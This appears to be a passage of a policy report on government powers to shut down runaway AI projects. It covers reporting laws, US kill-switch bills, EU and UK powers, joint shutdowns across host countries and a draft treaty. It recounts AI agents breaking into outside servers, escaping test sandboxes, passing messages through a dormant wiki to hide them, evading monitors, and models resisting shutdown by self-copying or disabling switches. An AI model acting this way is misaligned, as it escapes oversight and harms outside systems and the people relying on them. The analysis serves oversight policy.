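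The rating was reasonable for the data at stake, since OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But it barely reflected how the breach happened. An agent asked to research medical spending had broken into a government server on its own initiative, which could be an early sign of a much bigger problem. If officials rank reports by the damage already done, they will give a runaway project low priority until it does serious harm.

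Even with a prompt warning, the Australian government would have had little control over the model. It could have closed the portal, blocked traffic from OpenAI's servers and asked the US government for help, but shutting down the model was up to OpenAI or whoever had authority over the computers the model was using.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI paused parts of its own work three times that summer. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters on any task in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It gradually resumed this work after checking each type of task. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest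 models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI sent teams of agents to look for ways out of its test environments. Some reached the live internet, and engineers then closed the routes they had used.

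As far as the public record shows, no government ordered, checked or lifted any of these pauses. OpenAI decided when its safeguards were good enough, and it didn't announce the October restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened. On 22 October, when the models had already been training for three weeks, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

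The pauses show that a developer can stop work before a government learns that it should. OpenAI also lost time and money to them, so they were not merely symbolic. But none stopped all of the company's work, and OpenAI could have ended each one at any time. A developer that believed a rival was about to overtake it would have a strong reason to end a pause.

OpenAI has since sped up its internal alarms, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging dangerous behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The claim is plausible, but the company had already studied that attack, so it does not show how the system would handle one its designers had not imagined. According to the published description,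 the alerts go to OpenAI's own safety, security and research teams. The description does not mention any government.

### Reporting deadlines

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report some incidents, and New York will from January.

| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
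| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; the accompanying code of practice sets 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

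If all three laws had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, its reports would have been due in New York on 15 August, in the EU on 17 August and in California on 27 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian government two weeks after the last of these dates. Meeting New York's deadline would have cut the total delay from 83 days to 57, because 54 days would already have passed before discovery. The reports would have gone to American and European officials, and none of the three laws requires a developer to warn a foreign government whose website its agents have entered.

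OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report under these laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably falls outside that definition. The Hugging Face breach is less clear, and it fits the European code's cybersecurity category better. However, the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale.

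The starting point of the deadline matters as much as its length. If OpenAI had treated its discovery on 5 July as reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI itself would have decided whether the discovery was reportable, and its staff had already looked at the evidence and let the tests resume.

OpenAI took a similarly narrow view of an episode in the spring, when its agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* explains that the company knew but said nothing until Reuters reported it in September, because it did not consider it a security incident. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after outsiders reported it.

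On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for publishing cases of unexpected model behaviour. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify anyone outside the company, have no fixed timetable. Two days after the launch, an aide to the Australian minister was asking which category the Medicare breach belonged to. OpenAI also said it was working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

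At the October hearing, Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. He pointed to the week before, when the company had warned the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, compared with the 83 days Canberra had waited. He credited real-time monitoring of models in training, which raises an alarm if they use the internet in a way they should not. Such monitoring can shorten the time the company takes to detect an incident, which a reporting deadline cannot do.

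OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about past incidents, and its review goes back to tests in November 2025. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting regime, which the company says it would welcome.

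## Laws that would let a government order an AI system shut down

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the federal government order a developer to stop running a model. Officials currently have to rely on powers that Congress wrote for exports, military purchasing or wartime production. Neither bill has left committee. Both would depend on the developer to carry out the order, because neither gives officials a way to switch off a data centre themselves.

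### Two bills introduced on 23 July 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set up general federal oversight of frontier developers, and its section 8 deals with emergencies. The House's narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to maintain a working way to shut their systems down and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it.

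| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Which developers | Any that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | Those that offer others a model built with over $100 million of compute, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
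| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment and internal use | Inference, user access or the whole system; no mention of training |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Review | Hearing inside the Commerce Department; courts only after a final order | Secretary reconsiders within five days if asked; the D.C. Circuit hears petitions filed within 60 days |
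| Maximum penalties | $10 million a day; ten years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day for defying an order; $2 million a day for other violations |
| Checks on compliance | None in section 8 | Audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving non-public help with a cyber weapon or a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The secretary can act before anyone is hurt, but must find that the model poses such a risk.

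The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold for a shutdown order but makes the secretary wait. A model that hides its activity from a monitoring system can trigger an order even if it has caused no damage.

A FRONTIER Act order would begin as a provisional order. The secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent, and can skip advance notice if there is no time for it. The order binds the developer on receipt. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and to keep the restrictions in place after that, the secretary must replace it with a final order that sets out the facts in writing.

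Under section 8, courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except to hear constitutional challenges to the law itself. The government would have up to 45 days before a judge could consider any other challenge, whereas judges blocked both Truman's steel seizure and Hegseth's ban within a month. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never review it.

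Section 8 would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows about the order and takes part in the suspended work, so Amazon could be liable if it knowingly kept a banned training run going at New Carlisle. The order would automatically extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

The Kill Switch Act is stronger once an order has been issued. The developer would have to preserve the weights and its records of the system's activity, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would have to verify compliance only after the developer confirmed it, so a developer that stayed silent would not trigger the inspection. Officials would then have to rely on subpoenas, a lawsuit or fines, and they could impose fines only after a hearing. Another clause excuses any violation caused by a technical defect if the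 developer fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this clause would give a company whose kill switch failed during an emergency a month to repair it.

A developer that defied a shutdown order for two weeks would owe at most $280 million under the Kill Switch Act, or $140 million for a single continuing violation under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic could pay either amount out of the money it raised in November. Prison is probably a better deterrent, because a company can't serve a sentence on an executive's behalf. The FRONTIER Act would make anyone who wilfully directed a violation liable to imprisonment.

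### The Hugging Face breach under the Kill Switch Act

It isn't clear that the Kill Switch Act would have covered the breach. The bill applies to a company that offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. OpenAI easily qualifies if the phrase means large models in general, but not if it means the particular model involved. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025, and it never sold the research model responsible for most of the activity. The narrow reading would exempt every new model in its first year, which can't be what Lieu wanted. The broad reading makes more sense, but OpenAI's lawyers would argue for the narrow one.

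Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) takes covered systems to be those offered to third parties, and points to another obstacle. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an internal test. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.)

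The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. The Next Web described the models as having escaped a research sandbox. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the evaluation was running throughout. Congress could settle the point by ending the exclusion once a system affects outsiders who haven't agreed to take part.

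If the government won that argument, it would still need one of four kinds of covered incident:

| Covered incident | Whether the breach fits |
|---|---|
| Sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down | No sign of this in the published accounts |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage | No known deaths; the government would have to prove the damage |
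| Hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguable, because agents exchanged messages through an internal server, but OpenAI's alerts had picked up the activity |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer did not intend | The best fit, since OpenAI did not intend an attack on another company |

Even the last one is open to dispute, because OpenAI had prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation and could describe the attack as an intended goal pursued in an unintended place.

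The 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped much. OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version of the research model. If the 15 days had run from the first alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in.

The inspection could have helped, because OpenAI missed one version of the research model when it first believed the work had stopped. Officials would have had to check OpenAI's assurance, and a competent inspector with access to its cluster records might have found the remaining version sooner.

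### The same breach under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has no revenue test for emergency orders, so it would have covered OpenAI if the models involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. It explicitly covers internal use. Its list of reportable incidents includes loss of control of a model, and the exception for testing applies only to models that deceive their developer.

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. That is stricter than New York's law, because the developer can't postpone the deadline by delaying its decision about whether an incident occurred. An official could later argue that OpenAI knew enough on 5 July, and that its report was therefore due before the attack. OpenAI would answer that its staff had not understood what they were looking at.

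To issue an order, the commerce secretary would have had to claim that the models posed an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach caused no known casualties, but the test concerns future harm. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an attacker inside its systems could do widespread damage. An agent that attacks an outside company on its own initiative also fits the description of a cyberattack without human oversight. These facts were probably enough for a provisional order, though a final order would have needed stronger evidence.

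If the secretary had served the order on 21 July, when the public found out, it would have covered the research model and every version derived from it. OpenAI would have been in breach for as long as the forgotten version kept running, with a penalty of up to $10 million a day. But section 8 doesn't provide for a search for such versions, so the penalty would have depended on OpenAI finding the version and reporting it.

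### A runaway model that nobody outside has used

Suppose a developer keeps its best model for internal research. The model writes and tests the code for its successors, and each version works faster than the last. The model does what the researchers want for a month, then starts to evade their monitoring.

During that first month, the Kill Switch Act gives the government no grounds to act, because the model is pursuing the goal its developer set and there is no covered incident, however fast the work is going. If the model then evades monitoring, that is a covered incident, but the developer has 15 days to report it, and the bill may not apply to the developer at all. The bill exempts a laboratory with nothing on sale, whatever it has built, and covers one that sells other models only on the broad reading of "such technology".

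An order under the Kill Switch Act could still be effective if it arrived in time. A model that does research is running inference, which the secretary could order the developer to stop. It is less clear whether an order could stop training. The bill leaves training off the list of things an order can stop, but the list begins with "may include", so government lawyers could argue that it isn't complete.

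The FRONTIER Act is much better suited to this case, because the secretary could suspend the model's internal use and the training of its successor. An order would be easier to justify after the model began evading control than while it was only improving quickly. Even then, the secretary would have to connect its behaviour to a possible disaster on the scale the bill describes.

The secretary would also have to learn of the danger. The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verifier, with access to unredacted records, to review both internal use and released products. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a verifier that judges a model to be an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could serve an order the day after the referral, which would be quick enough for many emergencies.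 But the requirement would apply only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, and it would start up to a year after the Commerce Department licensed its first verifier. For smaller developers, the government would rely on their own reports.

The threshold of 10^26 operations could also exclude some dangerous models. At full speed, the chips at New Carlisle could perform that many operations in about a day and a half, so a project that relied on sheer computing power would pass the threshold quickly, but one that relied on better methods might not. The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for its V3 training run imply at most about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The under secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, Congress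 would have to change the law to cover them.

If the developer ignored the order, the attorney general could ask a federal court in Washington to enforce it. The judge would have to do so if the violation were proved, which might mean ordering Amazon to switch off the chips. Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter like Lutnick's, an allocation order under the Defense Production Act or an asset freeze would be unenforceable if officials issued it for that reason.

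The FRONTIER Act would therefore give a president a much firmer legal basis for acting against a developer that obeys orders, but remove several tools for dealing with one that refuses. This seems like a bad trade for handling a runaway project. Congress could keep the protection against arbitrary orders and still let officials cut off power or seize a site when a developer has defied a valid order.

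### Senator Kennedy's bill and the new Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed leaving control of shutdowns with the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to be able to shut it down. On 16 September he sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if nobody objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

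Kennedy's bill would have changed little in July, because OpenAI could already shut its models down but did not realize early on that it should. The bill also covers only models on sale, so a developer that kept its model in-house would not have to install the button.

At the time, Bernie Sanders had a bill before the Senate to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had one on AI safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected neither these bills nor Kennedy's to move.

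Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before 3 January, when bills that have not passed will lapse. It is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. His chances should improve next year, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. Democrats will also control both chambers, which they won in the November midterm elections. President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic bills, which is one reason to keep Republican co-sponsors.

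LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill's main political problem, which has little to do with shutdowns, is that it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. Lieu opposes federal rules that cap what states can require. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text a week later. It is unclear whether Obernolte will support the change.

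### Powers in Europe and Britain

The European Commission has an express power to take a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

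The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. But its powers apply to what developers sell in Europe. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a runaway model in a laboratory would largely fall outside it. After the Hugging Face breach, the Commission could perhaps have asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from European customers, while the research model kept running in the United States.

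The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring most data centres of one megawatt or more under cybersecurity regulation. It would also let ministers give regulated organisations directions when a cyber threat endangers national security. The government's example was an order to isolate high-risk systems. Ministers might be able to use this power to cut off an AI system that was attacking others from a British data centre, but the government designed it to protect the operator's computers rather than other people's.

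The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or security in the United Kingdom. The regulations can ban activities and allow officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, so ministers could use them to close a data centre. Ministers must show that existing laws would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use these powers even during the coronavirus pandemic, so nobody knows how courts would treat a shutdown.

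| Law or proposal | Reaches a model that is never released? | Reaches the physical site? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Indirectly, through landlords who know of the order and through the courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful; no if the developer sells nothing | Inspection only, after the developer confirms compliance |
| AI Emergency Button Act | No | No |
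| EU AI Act | Mostly no | No |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Possibly, if the model threatens computer systems | Yes, through directions to the operator |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes | Yes, including seizure |

Only the British emergency law clearly covers both the model and the building it runs in. None of the five largest AI sites listed earlier is in Britain, so the law would mainly be useful against a copy of a model running in that country.

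### The case against an express power

Anthropic's treatment in 2026 is a good reason to worry about misuse of shutdown powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could, without anyone else's agreement, shut down a disfavoured company's model for 45 days before an ordinary court challenge. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law or to the secretary's authority. It may not cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech, which was one of the grounds on which Anthropic won in San Francisco. Congress could fix this by letting a judge hear such a claim immediately while the order stayed in force.

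The Kill Switch Act gives companies earlier access to a court, but its orders never expire, so a company that had fixed the problem would have to persuade the secretary or the judges to lift the order.

Lieu says the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The June export order supports his argument, since Lutnick took Anthropic's models offline with a letter that offered no hearing and no end date. A FRONTIER Act order would have to state its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any corrective action that could remove the danger, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. Companies would be better off with those rules than with another improvised letter, but the rules would not protect them from every form of pressure. Hegseth's ban, for example, rested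 on supply-chain risk, which section 8 doesn't cover.

Paul objected to the possible effect on services that depend on AI, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar concern about businesses that rely on a model the government might turn off. A hospital or bank can lose an AI service without having done anything wrong, and it has no say in the developer's appeal.

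The sponsors' main reply is that officials don't have to turn everything off. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to order either a slowdown or a shutdown. Under the bill, the homeland security department must consider options such as moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and must take account of the risk to critical infrastructure. Such options would help, as they did in June when Anthropic's customers could go back to older Claude models. However, these requirements apply only to the rules the department writes in advance. The order itself has to be proportionate only to the incident, so the bill should also require the secretary to weigh the harm a shutdown would do.

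Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his own bill imperfect but necessary, and said lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts". Paul's concern matters least for internal research models, because no hospital depends on them. Congress could pass a shutdown power for those models first and take longer over the ones that customers use.

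Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks policymakers should concentrate on mandatory monitoring. He told NBC News that there aren't yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". Nobody has reported a system that its developer couldn't stop, but OpenAI's agents did take over a server, and OpenAI was slow to shut them all down. The summer's incidents support his emphasis on monitoring, since officials can't use a shutdown power if they don't know that anything is wrong. But with monitoring alone, a government that knew of a problem could only ask the developer to stop. Governments need both monitoring and a shutdown power. Of the two House bills, the FRONTIER Act does more to provide them because it pairs the emergency power with verifiers and quick reports.

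A kill switch might also fail when it is needed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that capable models can resist being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and have been caught trying all three. A breaker that a person has to open by hand is therefore safer than a software switch running on the same computers as the model. The Kill Switch Act leaves the technical details to the homeland security department's rules, so the department could require such a breaker.

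Neither kind of switch would shut down a copy running on somebody else's machines. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the company can't fix them after release. An escaped copy of a closed model would also be out of reach, as it would have been under the June export order.

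## Computing sites in several countries and a joint shutdown

A government can order the shutdown of a foreign data centre, but the order has no effect unless people at the site obey it. The largest AI sites are in the United States, though American developers have begun to build abroad, especially in the Gulf. If a developer can run its model at any of several sites in different countries, stopping the model may require several governments to act at about the same time.

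### Who controls Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned for 5 GW. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists its partners as Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* reports that G42 pays for the site and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* says that G42 probably owns the chips too. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the Emirati government would hardly need a legal power to give the company an order.

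The state also has leverage through the electricity supply. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) describes a state-backed solar and battery project and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres, and reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW in December 2026, with about 253,000 H100 equivalents, less than a third of the compute at New Carlisle. It expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, with about 2 million, more than any site has today. These dates rest on a satellite image from November 2025, before the war with Iran began. More recently, an executive at a state-owned AI company said work had never stopped, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first phase as almost finished. OpenAI may not end up being the only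 user. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had signed no lease by September.

The United States had influence over the UAE's data centres because it controlled exports of the chips they needed. A deal in May 2025 allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, and the UAE promised to help build equivalent infrastructure in the United States. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the first licences covered only data centres that American companies run in the UAE. G42 got its own licence in November 2025, for 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips. By February 2026 it had agreed to build a monitoring system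 that would let American officials check who was using its clusters, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for some buyers in the United Arab Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them as Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle. All other buyers there still need a licence. The approvals for G42 and Core42 lapse on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and the two companies are expected to become American by then. Bloomberg has reported exploratory talks about selling most of G42 to American companies, on which G42 would not comment.

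Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the United States gave up control over compute and got very little in return, and that limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centres disappeared along with the licences. The second complaint is partly out of date, because the July rule keeps the licence requirements in part 744 of the export regulations, where BIS put its November rule on remote access. G42 therefore still seems to need permission to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

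The reported conditions all concern who gets the chips and who uses them. None would let an American official stop a job because the model running it was dangerous. In an emergency, each government would have to use whatever else it had:

| Action at Stargate UAE | United States alone | UAE alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new chips arriving | Yes, by ending the approvals | Yes, at the border |
| Make OpenAI and Oracle stop work there | Yes, if it has a legal power that fits | Yes, by having G42 shut them out |
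| Cut the electricity | No | Yes |
| Take possession of the chips | Only by force | Yes |
| Keep the site running if the other wants it stopped | No | For a time, with the weights and enough skilled staff |

The last row matters most if the two governments disagree. If OpenAI encrypted the weights and held the keys in San Francisco, the UAE might be left with the chips but no frontier model. If a usable copy of the weights was in the building, the UAE could keep running the model without OpenAI, though it would struggle to get spare parts and software updates from Nvidia.

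### How compute is divided among countries

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States held about 75% of the computing performance of known AI clusters, China about 15%, and other countries about 10%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's total. China in particular has reason to hide its clusters, so its real share could be higher. The estimate is also twenty months old, and the industry has grown several-fold since.

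The United States still has the five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, which together have about 4.9 million H100 equivalents. The first phase of Stargate UAE would add 5% to that total.

These figures measure where the chips are, but a state's control also depends on who owns them. Amazon's servers in Bahrain count as Bahraini compute, but a US order to Amazon's headquarters would probably shut them down. At Stargate UAE, by contrast, an Emirati company owns the chips that an American company would use.

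A small share can still be enough for a dangerous project. Running at full speed, 253,000 H100 equivalents could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, in under five days. If the United States closed every site on its territory and the UAE did nothing, a developer with its weights in Abu Dhabi could keep training.

### When one government is enough

One government can stop a project in several countries if its own companies run all the sites. Amazon's engineers can shut down servers in Bahrain from the United States, and Amazon has too much business at home to ignore a lawful US order. A host government that wanted the project to continue could still interfere, and the local subsidiary might defy headquarters, as Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary did.

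One government could also shut down sites in several countries if it controlled the only supply of something they all use up. A single site depends on electricity in this way, but not on chips, because installed chips keep running when new supplies stop. American control over Nvidia therefore gives the US more leverage over the UAE's plans for 2028 than over what runs there next week.

A site is more likely to be shut down when two governments can each stop it. Suppose the United States could stop work at Stargate UAE through OpenAI and Oracle, and the UAE could stop it by cutting the power. If each had an independent 80% chance of acting within a week, the chance that neither acted and the site kept running would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

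A joint shutdown is much harder when the model can run at any site still operating, because every host government then has to act. This is usually true of inference. Training a successor is possible only at the few sites with enough connected chips, so only those sites need to be shut down to prevent it.

### Three hosts and one week

Suppose that a developer keeps its weights at sites in three countries, and that each host government is 80% likely to shut its site down within a week of the first warning. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three act is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The chance that none acts is only 0.8%, but there is a 48% chance that only one or two do. In that case, the project loses some of its compute and learns that governments are trying to shut down the rest.

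| Hosts that must all act | Each 80% likely | Each 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

The governments' decisions would be correlated, because they would read the same reports and consult one another. Suppose the evidence has a 75% chance of being convincing, and each government acts with 95% probability if it is convincing and 35% if it is weak. Each government is still 80% likely to act overall (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but the chance that all three do so rises to 65%. If all three always made the same decision, that chance would be 80%. Shared evidence cannot raise it further, because the chance that all three act cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one does.

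A joint shutdown also becomes less likely if each government tends to hold back when it thinks the others will deal with the problem, because their failures then fall on different occasions. In the worst case, the three 20% chances of failure never overlap, and all three governments act only 40% of the time.

A second week makes a joint shutdown more likely if the governments that have not yet acted are only slow. If each of them has an 80% chance of acting in that week, then by the end of it there is a 96% chance that any given host has acted and an 88% chance that all three have. But a government that has refused for a week probably has a reason, so the second week is likely to add less than this.

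A prior agreement can help more than shared evidence because it can make each government more likely to act. The governments could settle what evidence would justify a shutdown, who issues the order and what happens to the hospitals and banks that use the same servers. If that raised each government's probability of acting from 80% to 95%, all three would act 86% of the time.

The governments could also agree that any one of them may stop all the sites, for instance by requiring every operator to obey a notice from any member. If each of three governments were 80% likely to send the notice, at least one would do so 99% of the time. This arrangement would also increase the risk of false alarms. If each government had a 5% chance of sending a mistaken or malicious notice in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 14%. The United States and China seem unlikely to give each other this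 power, though close allies might accept it for a narrow class of emergencies.

Under any agreement, three governments shutting down a developer's sites together would need to cut the network links at all three within the same few minutes, though they could cut the power a little later. A developer can copy its weights abroad within minutes, so if the governments act on different days, the model may already have moved.

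### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with notes on each article. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a new technical body would run inspections.

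The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek's 2024 training run for V3 probably exceeded it, and every frontier model of 2026 used far more.

The draft would enforce the cap by controlling chips. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents would have to keep it at a declared site, where inspectors could check what it was doing. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so it would be hard to break the cap with a single cluster small enough to go undeclared. The technical body would also track chips from the factory onwards and could demand to inspect a suspicious site.

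Better methods would let developers do more with fewer operations, which would make a fixed cap too loose. The draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the part most open to cheating, because inspectors can count racks but would find little physical evidence of research done by a few people. Verification would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

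Countries that broke the rules would first face trade sanctions and similar pressure. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never joined. The draft treats such actions as self-defence, though a government outside the agreement would surely call them acts of war.

The draft's main advantage against a runaway project is that much of the work would already be done when the emergency came. Inspectors would know where the large clusters were, somebody would have the job of checking them, and governments would not have to decide from scratch whether the activity was allowed. The draft does less about existing models, because developers already have models good enough to help with AI research and a ban on large new training runs does not remove them. Inspectors would have to notice that a declared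 site meant to serve customers was doing something else.

The larger problem is getting anyone to sign. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, but they argue that it could appear quickly after a frightening incident and that governments would then need a text to start from. That seems right, but a verification system for the world's chips would take much longer to build than a text takes to sign.

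### The US–China incident channel

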